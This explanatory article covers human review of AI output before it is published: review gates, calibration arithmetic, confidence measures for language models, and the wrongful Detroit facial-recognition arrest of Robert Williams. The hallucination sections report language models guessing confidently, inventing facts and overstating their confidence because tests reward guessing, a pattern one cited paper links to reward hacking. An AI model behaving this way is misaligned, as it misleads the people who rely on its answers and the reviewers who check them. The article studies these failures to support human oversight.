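# Human Review of Uncertain AI Output Before It Is Published or Acted On

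## What it means for an AI system to propose and a person to decide

Many organisations let an AI system do the preparatory work for a decision and leave the decision to a person. The system may collect and sort documents, write a draft or plan an action, but nothing it produces takes effect until someone has looked at it and agreed. Newsrooms work this way with documents that a model has sorted, and hospitals with scans on which software has marked a suspected bleed. Programmers do the same with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The usual name for this arrangement is "human in the loop", though people also use that phrase for several other things.

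An imaginary public register of product safety receives 1,000 incident reports a day, about products such as a kettle whose handle came off, a toy with a loose magnet or a charger that smelled of burning. Forty of them warrant a public warning, but nobody knows in advance which ones. An AI system gathers and classifies the reports and drafts a warning for each one it picks out. A member of staff reads each draft and decides whether to publish it. Publishing a warning about a safe kettle harms its maker and makes readers slightly more likely to ignore the next warning. If the register fails to warn about a dangerous charger, people will keep using it.

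Each draft warning is a *proposal*, system output that has no effect until a person approves it. It waits at a *review gate*, a point where each proposal is held until a person, the *reviewer*, approves, changes or rejects it. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a working system with the same parts, built for AI agents that run in a programmer's terminal. The agent drafts an email or a plan, submits it to a server and waits. A person reads and edits the draft in a web browser, and the server returns the approval or correction to the agent.

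A gate also needs a next step for the output it rejects. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calls this the fallback: the system tries again, a person does the work by hand, or the case goes to someone more senior. Rejection alone does not produce a good result. If the reviewer rejects a badly drafted warning about a charger that does catch fire, the public still needs a warning.

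### Which parts of the work the system does

The standard way to describe how much of a job a machine has taken over comes from research on people who supervise machinery, such as pilots and plant operators. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages and grades the automation of each on a ten-level scale. Sheridan and Verplank had already devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The 2000 paper added the idea that a designer could automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all.

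| Stage | In the register | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting the day's 1,000 reports | The system |
| Analysing it | Sorting the reports by hazard and scoring them | The system |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing whether to issue a warning, and with what wording | The system proposes, the reviewer decides |
| Carrying it out | Publishing the warning | Staff or software, once the reviewer has approved |

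"Gather, classify, propose" therefore covers the first two stages and part of the third. The system reduces an open question (what should the register do about these reports?) to a yes-or-no question (should it publish this text?), which the reviewer answers. Software may well handle the last stage too, by posting the warning as soon as the reviewer clicks, but the reviewer still makes the decision because only that click can trigger the posting.

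Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. People often combine these steps and call the result "the AI's decision". In the register, the prediction is the score that the model attaches to each report. The score's usefulness depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the output is right. The draft warning is a recommendation. Only the reviewer's approval is a decision, and publishing the warning is the execution.

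An automated system affects the reviewer's decision before the review begins, because it has already chosen which reports belong together, which hazard they describe and which details go in the first sentence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police force in Durham, England, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of undue deference, since officers would also agree with a tool that was right. Still, the EDPS sensibly concludes from such cases that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system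 as if it were operating on its own and oversee it accordingly.

When the early stages are automated, the system can also determine the outcome of reports that never become proposals. Suppose it files one of the 40 serious reports under "no action". It writes no draft, so nothing reaches the gate for the reviewer to reject. Not publishing a warning is also an outcome, so the system has in effect completed all four stages for that report by itself. Although a person approved every warning the register published, its staff cannot claim that a person made every decision not to publish one.

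Some researchers dislike such scales because they suggest that people must lose control as machines gain it. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents the four-stage model alongside later alternatives, including a framework that Ben Shneiderman published in 2020. Shneiderman rejected this trade-off and argued for systems that are both highly automated and highly controllable. The register shows that this is possible, at least for what it publishes, because software reads all 1,000 reports, far more than a small staff could, and a person still controls every warning that goes out. The four stages remain useful for finding where human control stops.

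### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it has several origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace three of them in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise a consequential act; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. As a result, the term covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

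Baum and Laux propose to sort the cases by cause and effect, asking what happens if the person does nothing. A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A human is *on the loop*, and more like a switch, if the process produces its output by default and the person can step in to stop or change it.

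Approval and veto are adjacent levels on the older ten-level scale. At level five the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level six it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the scale presents a change in kind as one more step, and the register example supports them. If the reviewer is off sick and nobody has arranged cover, the public sees no warnings when each one needs approval, but sees all of them, including the wrong ones, when they go out unless someone vetoes them within the hour.

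If nobody reviews the output in time, a gate delays publication, while a veto window lets the output go out unchecked. Requiring approval beforehand gives the most control over what is published, but not necessarily the most safety, because which failure is worse depends on the case. Delay is clearly less harmful than publishing a doubtful complaint about a named manufacturer. But if a charger is setting fire to bedrooms, a day's delay may do more damage than a clumsy paragraph, and an organisation might reasonably use a veto window only for urgent hazards like this.

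A third possibility is that the person reviews the output only after it has taken effect. A reviewer who reads yesterday's warnings this morning can correct or withdraw one, but cannot help the shopper who has already thrown the kettle away. Large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. Software may make the first decision to remove a post, and EU rules on copyright and digital services then bring in "appropriately qualified staff", according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on public law. A person who complains may get the post restored, but by then it may have been missing for days.

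Later review can prevent future mistakes. Baum and Laux class it as a delayed form of being on the loop, aimed at how the system will behave in future. Someone notices a pattern in the logs and adjusts a setting or has the model retrained. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight, while a designer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance across many patients, and eventually retrains it, is exercising systemic oversight. The register needs both, because a reviewer who checks drafts one at a time before publication may never notice that those about toys have been getting worse since March.

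Review happens beforehand if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long the output waits. For example, a reviewer who reads all of the system's drafts from that day at five o'clock, before any are published, is still reviewing beforehand. The EDPS singles out the period before output takes effect as the time when oversight can matter most.

A person's position can also differ from one part of a system to another. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The register's reviewer is likewise in the loop for publishing warnings, but is on the loop for reports filed under "no action" only if someone has arranged for a person to look at them.

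Builders of AI agents mix these arrangements freely. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common patterns: the agent pauses for approval before each consequential action, acts and then shows the result for inspection, or runs alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. The signal might be sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. In the five-level scheme for agents that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts, the user at the fourth level is called an "approver". The term can mislead, because the agent at that level seeks approval only in specified risky situations, so the user decides far less than the register's reviewer does.

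### Why have a person decide at all

Organisations say they have a person review AI output before it is used because the output may be wrong and because someone must answer for the consequences. They usually give these reasons together, but the two are separate and require different things.

If the register's system never made a mistake, nobody would need to check its warnings for mistakes, but a manufacturer named in a warning would still want somebody who could explain the decision, hear a complaint and withdraw the warning if circumstances changed. In some fields the law also requires a person. If errors were the only concern, the register should use whatever catches the most errors at an acceptable cost, and that need not be a person. Tan ran an engineering workflow for a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing, in which an AI system wrote the program that generates the part's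 geometry. The program entered the analysis after passing 23 automatic checks. People decided what such checks could not settle, including whether the design was adequate as engineering.

Tan also states exactly what a human sign-off guarantees. The process must identify a person with the authority to decide, record that person's acceptance, mark which material came from AI, and keep the rationale and the evidence consulted. If it does all this, no AI draft goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance, but that doesn't establish how likely the draft is to be correct. The register could meet all these conditions and still publish wrong warnings, each with a name and time attached. This is a practical risk because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

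The opposite failure, which Gaube and colleagues warn about, is to give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A reviewer with a few seconds per draft and no access to the original reports is in that position. Their signature gives the public someone to blame but does very little to reduce errors. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a person who clicks "approve" on everything is still in the loop, because the process cannot run without the click, but is not overseeing the process.

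Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and argue that "human in the loop" mostly serves to make systems sound safe. They accept that the phrase has proper uses, but not in the decision systems that dominate today. They are right that the phrase alone is no evidence of safety, but their broader judgement is sweeping. Whether it holds for a particular review gate depends on how many wrong proposals the reviewers stop, which an organisation can measure.

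The American investigative newsroom ProPublica separates the two reasons in its published rules on AI. Under "Accountability", its journalists are responsible for everything it publishes, and staff must review any AI work that goes into it. Under "Verification", the newsroom treats AI-generated material as "unverified source material" and checks facts and claims independently before publication. ProPublica's *Code of Ethics* repeats both duties. Calling a model's output "unverified source material" puts it on a level with a stranger's tip, which a reporter checks, rather than a colleague's draft, which an editor polishes.

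A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune followed this rule. The reporters gave a model some confirmed cases and a set of keywords, and had it search a large collection of disciplinary reports from Utah's licensing agency for those about sexual misconduct by mental health professionals. According to ProPublica, two reporters then reviewed each result and used licensing records to confirm that the model had categorised it correctly. Because those records did not come from the model, its sorting errors could not affect them. This kind of check catches reports the model wrongly selected, but someone has to read the reports it did not select to find any it missed.

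## What a model's confidence score does and does not say

The register's system attaches a score between 0 and 1 to every incident report. A reviewer who sees 0.90 beside a draft warning will probably read it as a 90% chance that the product is dangerous. The calculation behind the score does not by itself produce a probability, so that reading is safe only if someone has compared the system's past scores with what turned out to be true.

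### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, here "serious" and "not serious". A simple one starts from a fixed value, adds or subtracts a weight for each feature it finds in the report, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the starting value is −3.2, the word "smoke" adds 2.6 and the word "charger" adds 1.4. A report with both words has a total of 0.8. The usual conversion is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the total, and it gives this report a score of 0.69. A report with neither word stays at −3.2 and scores 0.04.

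The weights come from training. Developers collect past reports that staff have labelled as serious or not, run them through the classifier, and let software adjust the weights a little at a time so that the scores move closer to the labels. A modern neural network has millions or billions of weights and can use context, so that "smoke alarm" does not count as smoke. Its last step still usually converts a total to a score.

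If the developers doubled the starting value and every weight, the smoking charger would score 0.83 instead of 0.69, but all 1,000 reports would stay in the same order. A classifier can therefore rank dangerous products above the others very well even if its scores are wrong as probabilities.

### Why a 95% accurate classifier is mostly wrong when it raises a flag

Suppose the system receives 1,000 reports on a typical day, 40 of which matter, and flags each report that scores above some cut-off. It flags 36 of the 40 that matter and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960. It is right about those 36 and the 912 harmless reports it leaves alone, which is 948 out of 1,000, or 94.8%. But only 36 of its 84 flags are right, or 43%. The reviewer sees only the flagged reports, so more than half of the reports they see were flagged wrongly.

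The cause is the *base rate*, meaning how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases. Only 4% of the reports are serious. The classifier makes a mistake on just 5% of the harmless ones, but there are 24 times as many of those. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from the percentages alone:

chance that a flagged report is serious = (0.90 × 0.04) / (0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96) = 0.036 / 0.084 = 43%

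A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a report is serious from 4% to 43%, while an unflagged report has a 0.4% chance (4 in 916). Accuracy, however, is a poor measure of such a system. A program that never flagged anything would miss every dangerous product, yet it would be right on 96% of reports, more often than the classifier.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it by comparing a model to a weather forecaster, an idea from a 1982 paper by Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should equal the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement applies to each level of confidence separately, so it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast and about 20% of the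 days with a 20% forecast.

To check the register's classifier in this way, staff would group a day's reports by score, establish which ones were really serious, and compare. The result might look like this:

| Average score in the group | Reports | Serious | Share serious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.70 | 54 | 15 | 28% | 42 points |
| 0.01 | 916 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.6 points |

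Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of reports, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of that group that is serious and cₖ the group's average score. For the table, the ECE is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. It is this low mainly because the average includes 916 easy reports. Among the 84 flagged reports alone, the error is 34 points, ten times as large. An organisation that buys a system based on its ECE should ask which cases were used to calculate it.

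The other common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the score of report i, and yᵢ is 1 if the report was serious and 0 if it was not. Lower is better for both measures. If every report has exactly its group's average score, the classifier's Brier score is 0.032. A program that gave all 1,000 reports a score of 0.04 would have an ECE of zero, because 4% of them are serious, but its scores would not separate the serious reports from the others. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.038, because the Brier score depends on this separation as well as on how well the scores match the observed frequencies.

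Poor calibration is often easy to repair. The register could display 0.70 wherever the classifier produces 0.90, and 0.28 wherever it produces 0.70, because those are the shares of reports that proved serious at each score. Correcting the lowest group as well lowers the Brier score to 0.021. These corrections don't change which 84 reports are flagged or which four serious ones go unnoticed, but the reviewer now sees a score that matches the share of such reports that proved serious.

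### Where a language model's sentences come from

A language model writes the register's drafts. It works differently from a classifier, although its last step is similar. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw that favors more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

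Suppose the draft has reached "The charger overheated because of a faulty". The model might give "battery" a probability of 0.5, "cable" 0.3 and "circuit" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Any of the three makes a grammatical sentence that sounds like an official notice. The sentence will name a cause even if no customer has reported one.

The 0.5 for "battery" describes how such sentences tend to continue, not the probability that this charger had a bad battery. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. *Certainty robustness* (2026) adds that a high token probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training data, so it does not guarantee accuracy.

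Language models write fluently because grammar and tone follow patterns that recur in almost all their training data, but many facts follow no pattern. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. All three answers were in the requested format, and nothing in their wording showed that they were invented. Because the model can write a false draft as well as a true one, a reader cannot judge whether a draft is true by how polished it is.

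### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A classifier gives a score with each result, but for a language model someone has to choose how to get one. Almost all methods rely on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its own statement of how confident it is, or whether it gives the same answer when asked again. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations.

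*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calculates confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would get a confidence of 0.71. This takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but not every supplier gives customers access to them. The score also reflects the wording as much as the claim. If "battery" and "cell" would both be correct, the probability is split between them and each looks less certain than it should. One remedy, semantic entropy, samples several answers and groups them by meaning before measuring the uncertainty.

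Asking the model is simpler. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researchers show the model a question and its own full answer, ask it to rate its confidence that the answer is correct from 0 to 100, and divide the number by 100. In a variant, they ask whether the answer is true or false and use the probability the model gives to the token for "true". The stated percentage is generated text and can be as unreliable as the rest of the output. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with three to nine billion parameters, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so the figure would not help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models can do better, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that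 found systematic overconfidence, and large changes in stated confidence when researchers reworded the request.

The third method is to put the same question to the model several times. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. Kalai's birthday shows why this can work: three attempts produced three different dates, so agreement was only one in three, and a reviewer who saw all three would know not to trust any of them. The same paper also contains a case where the method would mislead. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" every time, so at least half of the answers agreed on a wrong number. Repeated sampling exposes details that the model makes up afresh on each attempt, but not errors that it makes consistently. Ten samples also cost about ten times as much as one.

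Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three conflicting results: one team found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third found agreement between samples better than stated confidence. The paper found that which method performs best can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. A model's accuracy also affects its ECE. A model that claims 95% confidence every time has an ECE of zero on a test where 95% of its answers are right and 35 points on a harder test where 60% are right, although its confidence score can't separate right answers from wrong ones on either test. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* therefore argues for comparing models only after controlling for accuracy.

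Hedges in a draft may also help a little. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) translates each hedge into a range of probabilities and treats it as a fourth signal, alongside token probabilities, repeated samples and stated percentages. It cites research from 2025 in which hedges were often better calibrated than other measures that require just one answer and no access to the model's internals. So an explicit "probably" can carry information, even though the smoothness of a sentence does not. None of these findings settles which method the register should use. It would have to try the methods on its own reports, where staff can find out which drafts were right.

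### The argument that training and tests reward guessing

A "hallucination" is a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are ordinary statistical errors, and that they persist because of how developers grade their models.

The statistical part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The researchers compare writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. They imagine a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove a lower limit on the errors in the model's own writing:

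error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The ratio in brackets is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and standard pretraining tends to make it small. That leaves the first term. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will write false ones, even if every sentence in its training data was true.

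The researchers can estimate roughly how often a model will make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often in the training data, but they are more likely to get the birthday wrong for someone mentioned only in an obituary.

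Because δ is in the formula, a pretrained model that never made such errors would have to be badly calibrated. Calibration only requires that answers with 60% confidence be wrong 40% of the time, not that the model withhold them. A model can always avoid the error by replying "I don't know", which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

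Developers could teach models to say "I don't know" in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to judge models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit.

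*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proposes stating a confidence target in each test question as a remedy. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. In general, for a target t the penalty is t / (1 − t), which makes an answer worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds t. With 60% confidence and a 90% target, an answer would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so the model does better to decline. The paper calls for this change in the main tests already in use, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

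Other researchers have narrowed the claim or rejected it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it holds most firmly for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some indication of the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes but do not separate them by experiment: models cannot retrieve the fact, and they gain nothing by declining to answer. Better grading would help only with the second cause.

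In recent tests, language models declined questions they could not have answered more often than questions they could have, so they have some ability to tell when to say "I don't know". This is evidence against the broadest objection, from *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), that a model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer and so "cannot determine when an abstention is appropriate", whatever the tests reward. On this view, "I don't know" is one more phrase that the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, which may be a fair description of how the phrase arises.

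### How often current models guess

Those results come from AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer. The model gets no documents or search tools. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

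The firm publishes a figure that it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. "Guessing rate" would be a more accurate name, although the rate excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct.

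In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right, after Claude Fable 5.2, which left fewer questions on which it could guess, so its 59% rate does not mean that it is wrong 59% of the time.

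The October announcement also gives each model's net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Together with the guessing rate or the accuracy, that is enough to work out roughly how often three of the models were wrong:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
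| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 4% |

The last column, which leaves out partially correct answers, is closest to a reviewer's experience. About one in five answers from Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong, compared with one in 25 from Gemini 4 Argon. Argon achieved this by leaving about half of the questions unanswered, and in a workplace someone else would have to deal with those. Still, about 96% of the answers it chose to give were right, on hard questions and without outside help, which is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot tell when to decline.

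A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, on the leaderboard for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with older ones. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The firm has also moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its main ranking now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not guessing, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

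None of these rates predicts how many of the register's draft warnings will be wrong, because the test measures what models can recall unaided, while the register's model works from the customer's report. The rates are more useful for anticipating what a model may do when a report leaves something out. If a report does not mention the charger's model number, a model that tends to guess is more likely to supply one.

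### Why calibration fails when the cases change

A calibration result holds for cases like the ones it was measured on. The simplest thing that can change is the base rate. A report with the same wording gets the same score however many serious reports arrive that day, but the share of flags that are right changes. Suppose serious reports fall from 40 a day to 10, and the classifier is exactly as good as before. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990, so 15% of its flags are right, down from 43%. If a batch of faulty heaters raises the number of serious reports to 200, it finds 180 and wrongly flags 40, so 82% of its flags are right.

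Staff can correct for this if they know the new base rate. They first convert the old probability into odds, which for the flagged reports are 36 to 48, or 0.75. The odds that a report is serious have dropped from 1:24 to 1:99, so they multiply 0.75 by 24/99 and get odds of 0.18, which is a probability of 15%. The correction works only if serious and harmless reports still look the way they used to.

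New reports often differ from the ones a classifier learned from. A new kind of product, such as an electric scooter, may fail in ways that no earlier report described. Customers may start to use AI to write their complaints, so that a scratched kettle becomes a "potential safety hazard". The weights that the classifier learned from older reports then become misleading, and no formula can correct them without new examples that people have checked. Language models have the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues give the example that some models answer wrongly when asked which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which is worded differently from the familiar riddle.

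*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much worse calibration can be on unfamiliar questions. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, took the majority answer, and averaged the confidence the model had stated in the answers that agreed with it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6 points on questions like those used in training and 30.5 points on unfamiliar ones. A training method designed to improve calibration reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, which left the error on unfamiliar questions slightly above the original error on familiar ones.

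Calibration can also change when the supplier updates the model, even if the reports stay the same. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. A register that had matched its displayed percentages to the earlier model would have to check a new sample of reports and recalculate them.

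## How a probable answer comes to be read as a fact

A calibrated score helps only the people who see it. By the time a warning reaches a shop's website, or an officer knocks on a suspect's door, a plain statement has usually replaced the score. This can happen without bad faith. People and programs shorten messages when they pass them on, and words that express doubt are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

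### From a score to a statement

Suppose a customer tells the register, "My charger smelled of burning and I think it may have scorched the duvet, but there was a lamp on the bed too." The classifier gives this report a score of 0.70, and only 28% of reports with that score turn out to be serious. But the system flags everything above 0.50, so it enters "serious: yes" in the database, the same entry it makes for reports that score 0.90, of which 70% are serious. Of the day's 84 flagged reports, 54 are in the 0.70 group.

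The threshold is sensible, since a 28% chance that a charger is dangerous is well worth someone's time. But a colleague can mistake "serious: yes" for a finding about the charger, when it means only that the score was above 0.50. Lenders similarly turn credit scores into refusals, and the EU's highest court held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing such a score can itself count as a decision.

Next, someone copies the label without the score. A colleague exports the flagged reports to a spreadsheet with columns for the product, the maker and the hazard. A month later, another colleague counts the rows and writes that one manufacturer has had four serious incidents. If all four reports scored 0.70 and were unrelated, the expected number of serious ones is about 1.1. The chance that none was serious is 27%, and the chance that all four were is 0.6%. The second colleague cannot work this out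 because the spreadsheet has no scores.

The language model that drafts the warning can also remove the customer's doubts. "I think it may have scorched the duvet" becomes "scorched a duvet", and the draft leaves out the lamp. The classifier's score can't make up for this, because it reflects uncertainty about whether the report is serious, not about what burned the duvet. A reviewer who reads only the draft has no reason to ask about a lamp.

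### The arrest of Robert Williams

Documents from a Detroit case show each of these losses. Facial recognition software converts a face into a mathematical description, called a template, and calculates how similar two templates are. Police use it to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photos of known people. King (2023) explains in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* that this similarity score is not directly tied to a statistical degree of confidence. The range of scores also varies between algorithms, so no single score means "match" in all of them. Williams's lawyers hired King, but these are standard points about the technology.

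In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was badly lit, and the thief wore a baseball cap and never faced the camera. In March 2019 the Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, where an examiner, Jennifer Coulson, cropped one and ran a facial recognition search. King estimates that the face in the cropped still measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Suppliers had told him they could work with about 35 if the image was otherwise nearly ideal.

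Two algorithms searched about 49 million photos, and each returned 243 candidates. In *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson, the examiner, confirmed that each algorithm always returned either 243 photos or none, so the number doesn't show how many good matches there were. A system set up like this can produce a list of candidates even if the thief is not in the database. A third search, of FBI photos, found nothing.

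An expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams came ninth on one algorithm's list. The other algorithm's list did not include him, and neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was also in the database. Both facts counted against the match. Coulson compared the features of the two faces and chose Williams as a lead, although she rated the still image "poor" and noted that she could not see the hairline, ears, eyebrows or chin. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it.

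Coulson herself did not regard the result as an identification. When a lawyer said in the deposition that the search had "identified" Williams, she objected to the word. Her lead report also carried a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not give grounds for an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, described what happened next in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint gives one side's account but quotes the police documents directly.

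| Step | What reached the next person | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computer search | 486 photos, ranked by similarity on two lists | Any measure of how likely a photo was to show the thief |
| Lead report | One photo of Williams, with the bold warning | The similarity score and all other candidates |
| Photo line-up | A security contractor's choice of Williams | The fact that she had seen the thief only on video |
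| Warrant request | "a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams" | The warning, the poor quality of the still and the age of the licence photo |

The line-up added almost nothing to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The contractor had not been in the shop. She compared Williams's photo with an image from the same video used for the software's search, and according to the complaint, a detective had already told her there was a facial recognition match. Even with a real witness, a line-up is a weak check on such software. In The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), the psychologist Gary Wells explains that the software may have picked someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people could not tell them apart.

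A magistrate issued the warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in a crowded cell. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false facial recognition match.

### Later arrests, and the rule that a match is only a lead

Before Detroit police arrested Williams, they already had the obvious remedy, a rule that officers may treat a match as a tip but never as proof. ACLU of Maryland quotes a 2019 Detroit policy under which a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION", and the complaint dates the policy's first version to April, three months before the line-up. Both the policy and the lead report had the right wording, in capitals. King thinks the detectives either ignored the printed warning or did not understand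 it.

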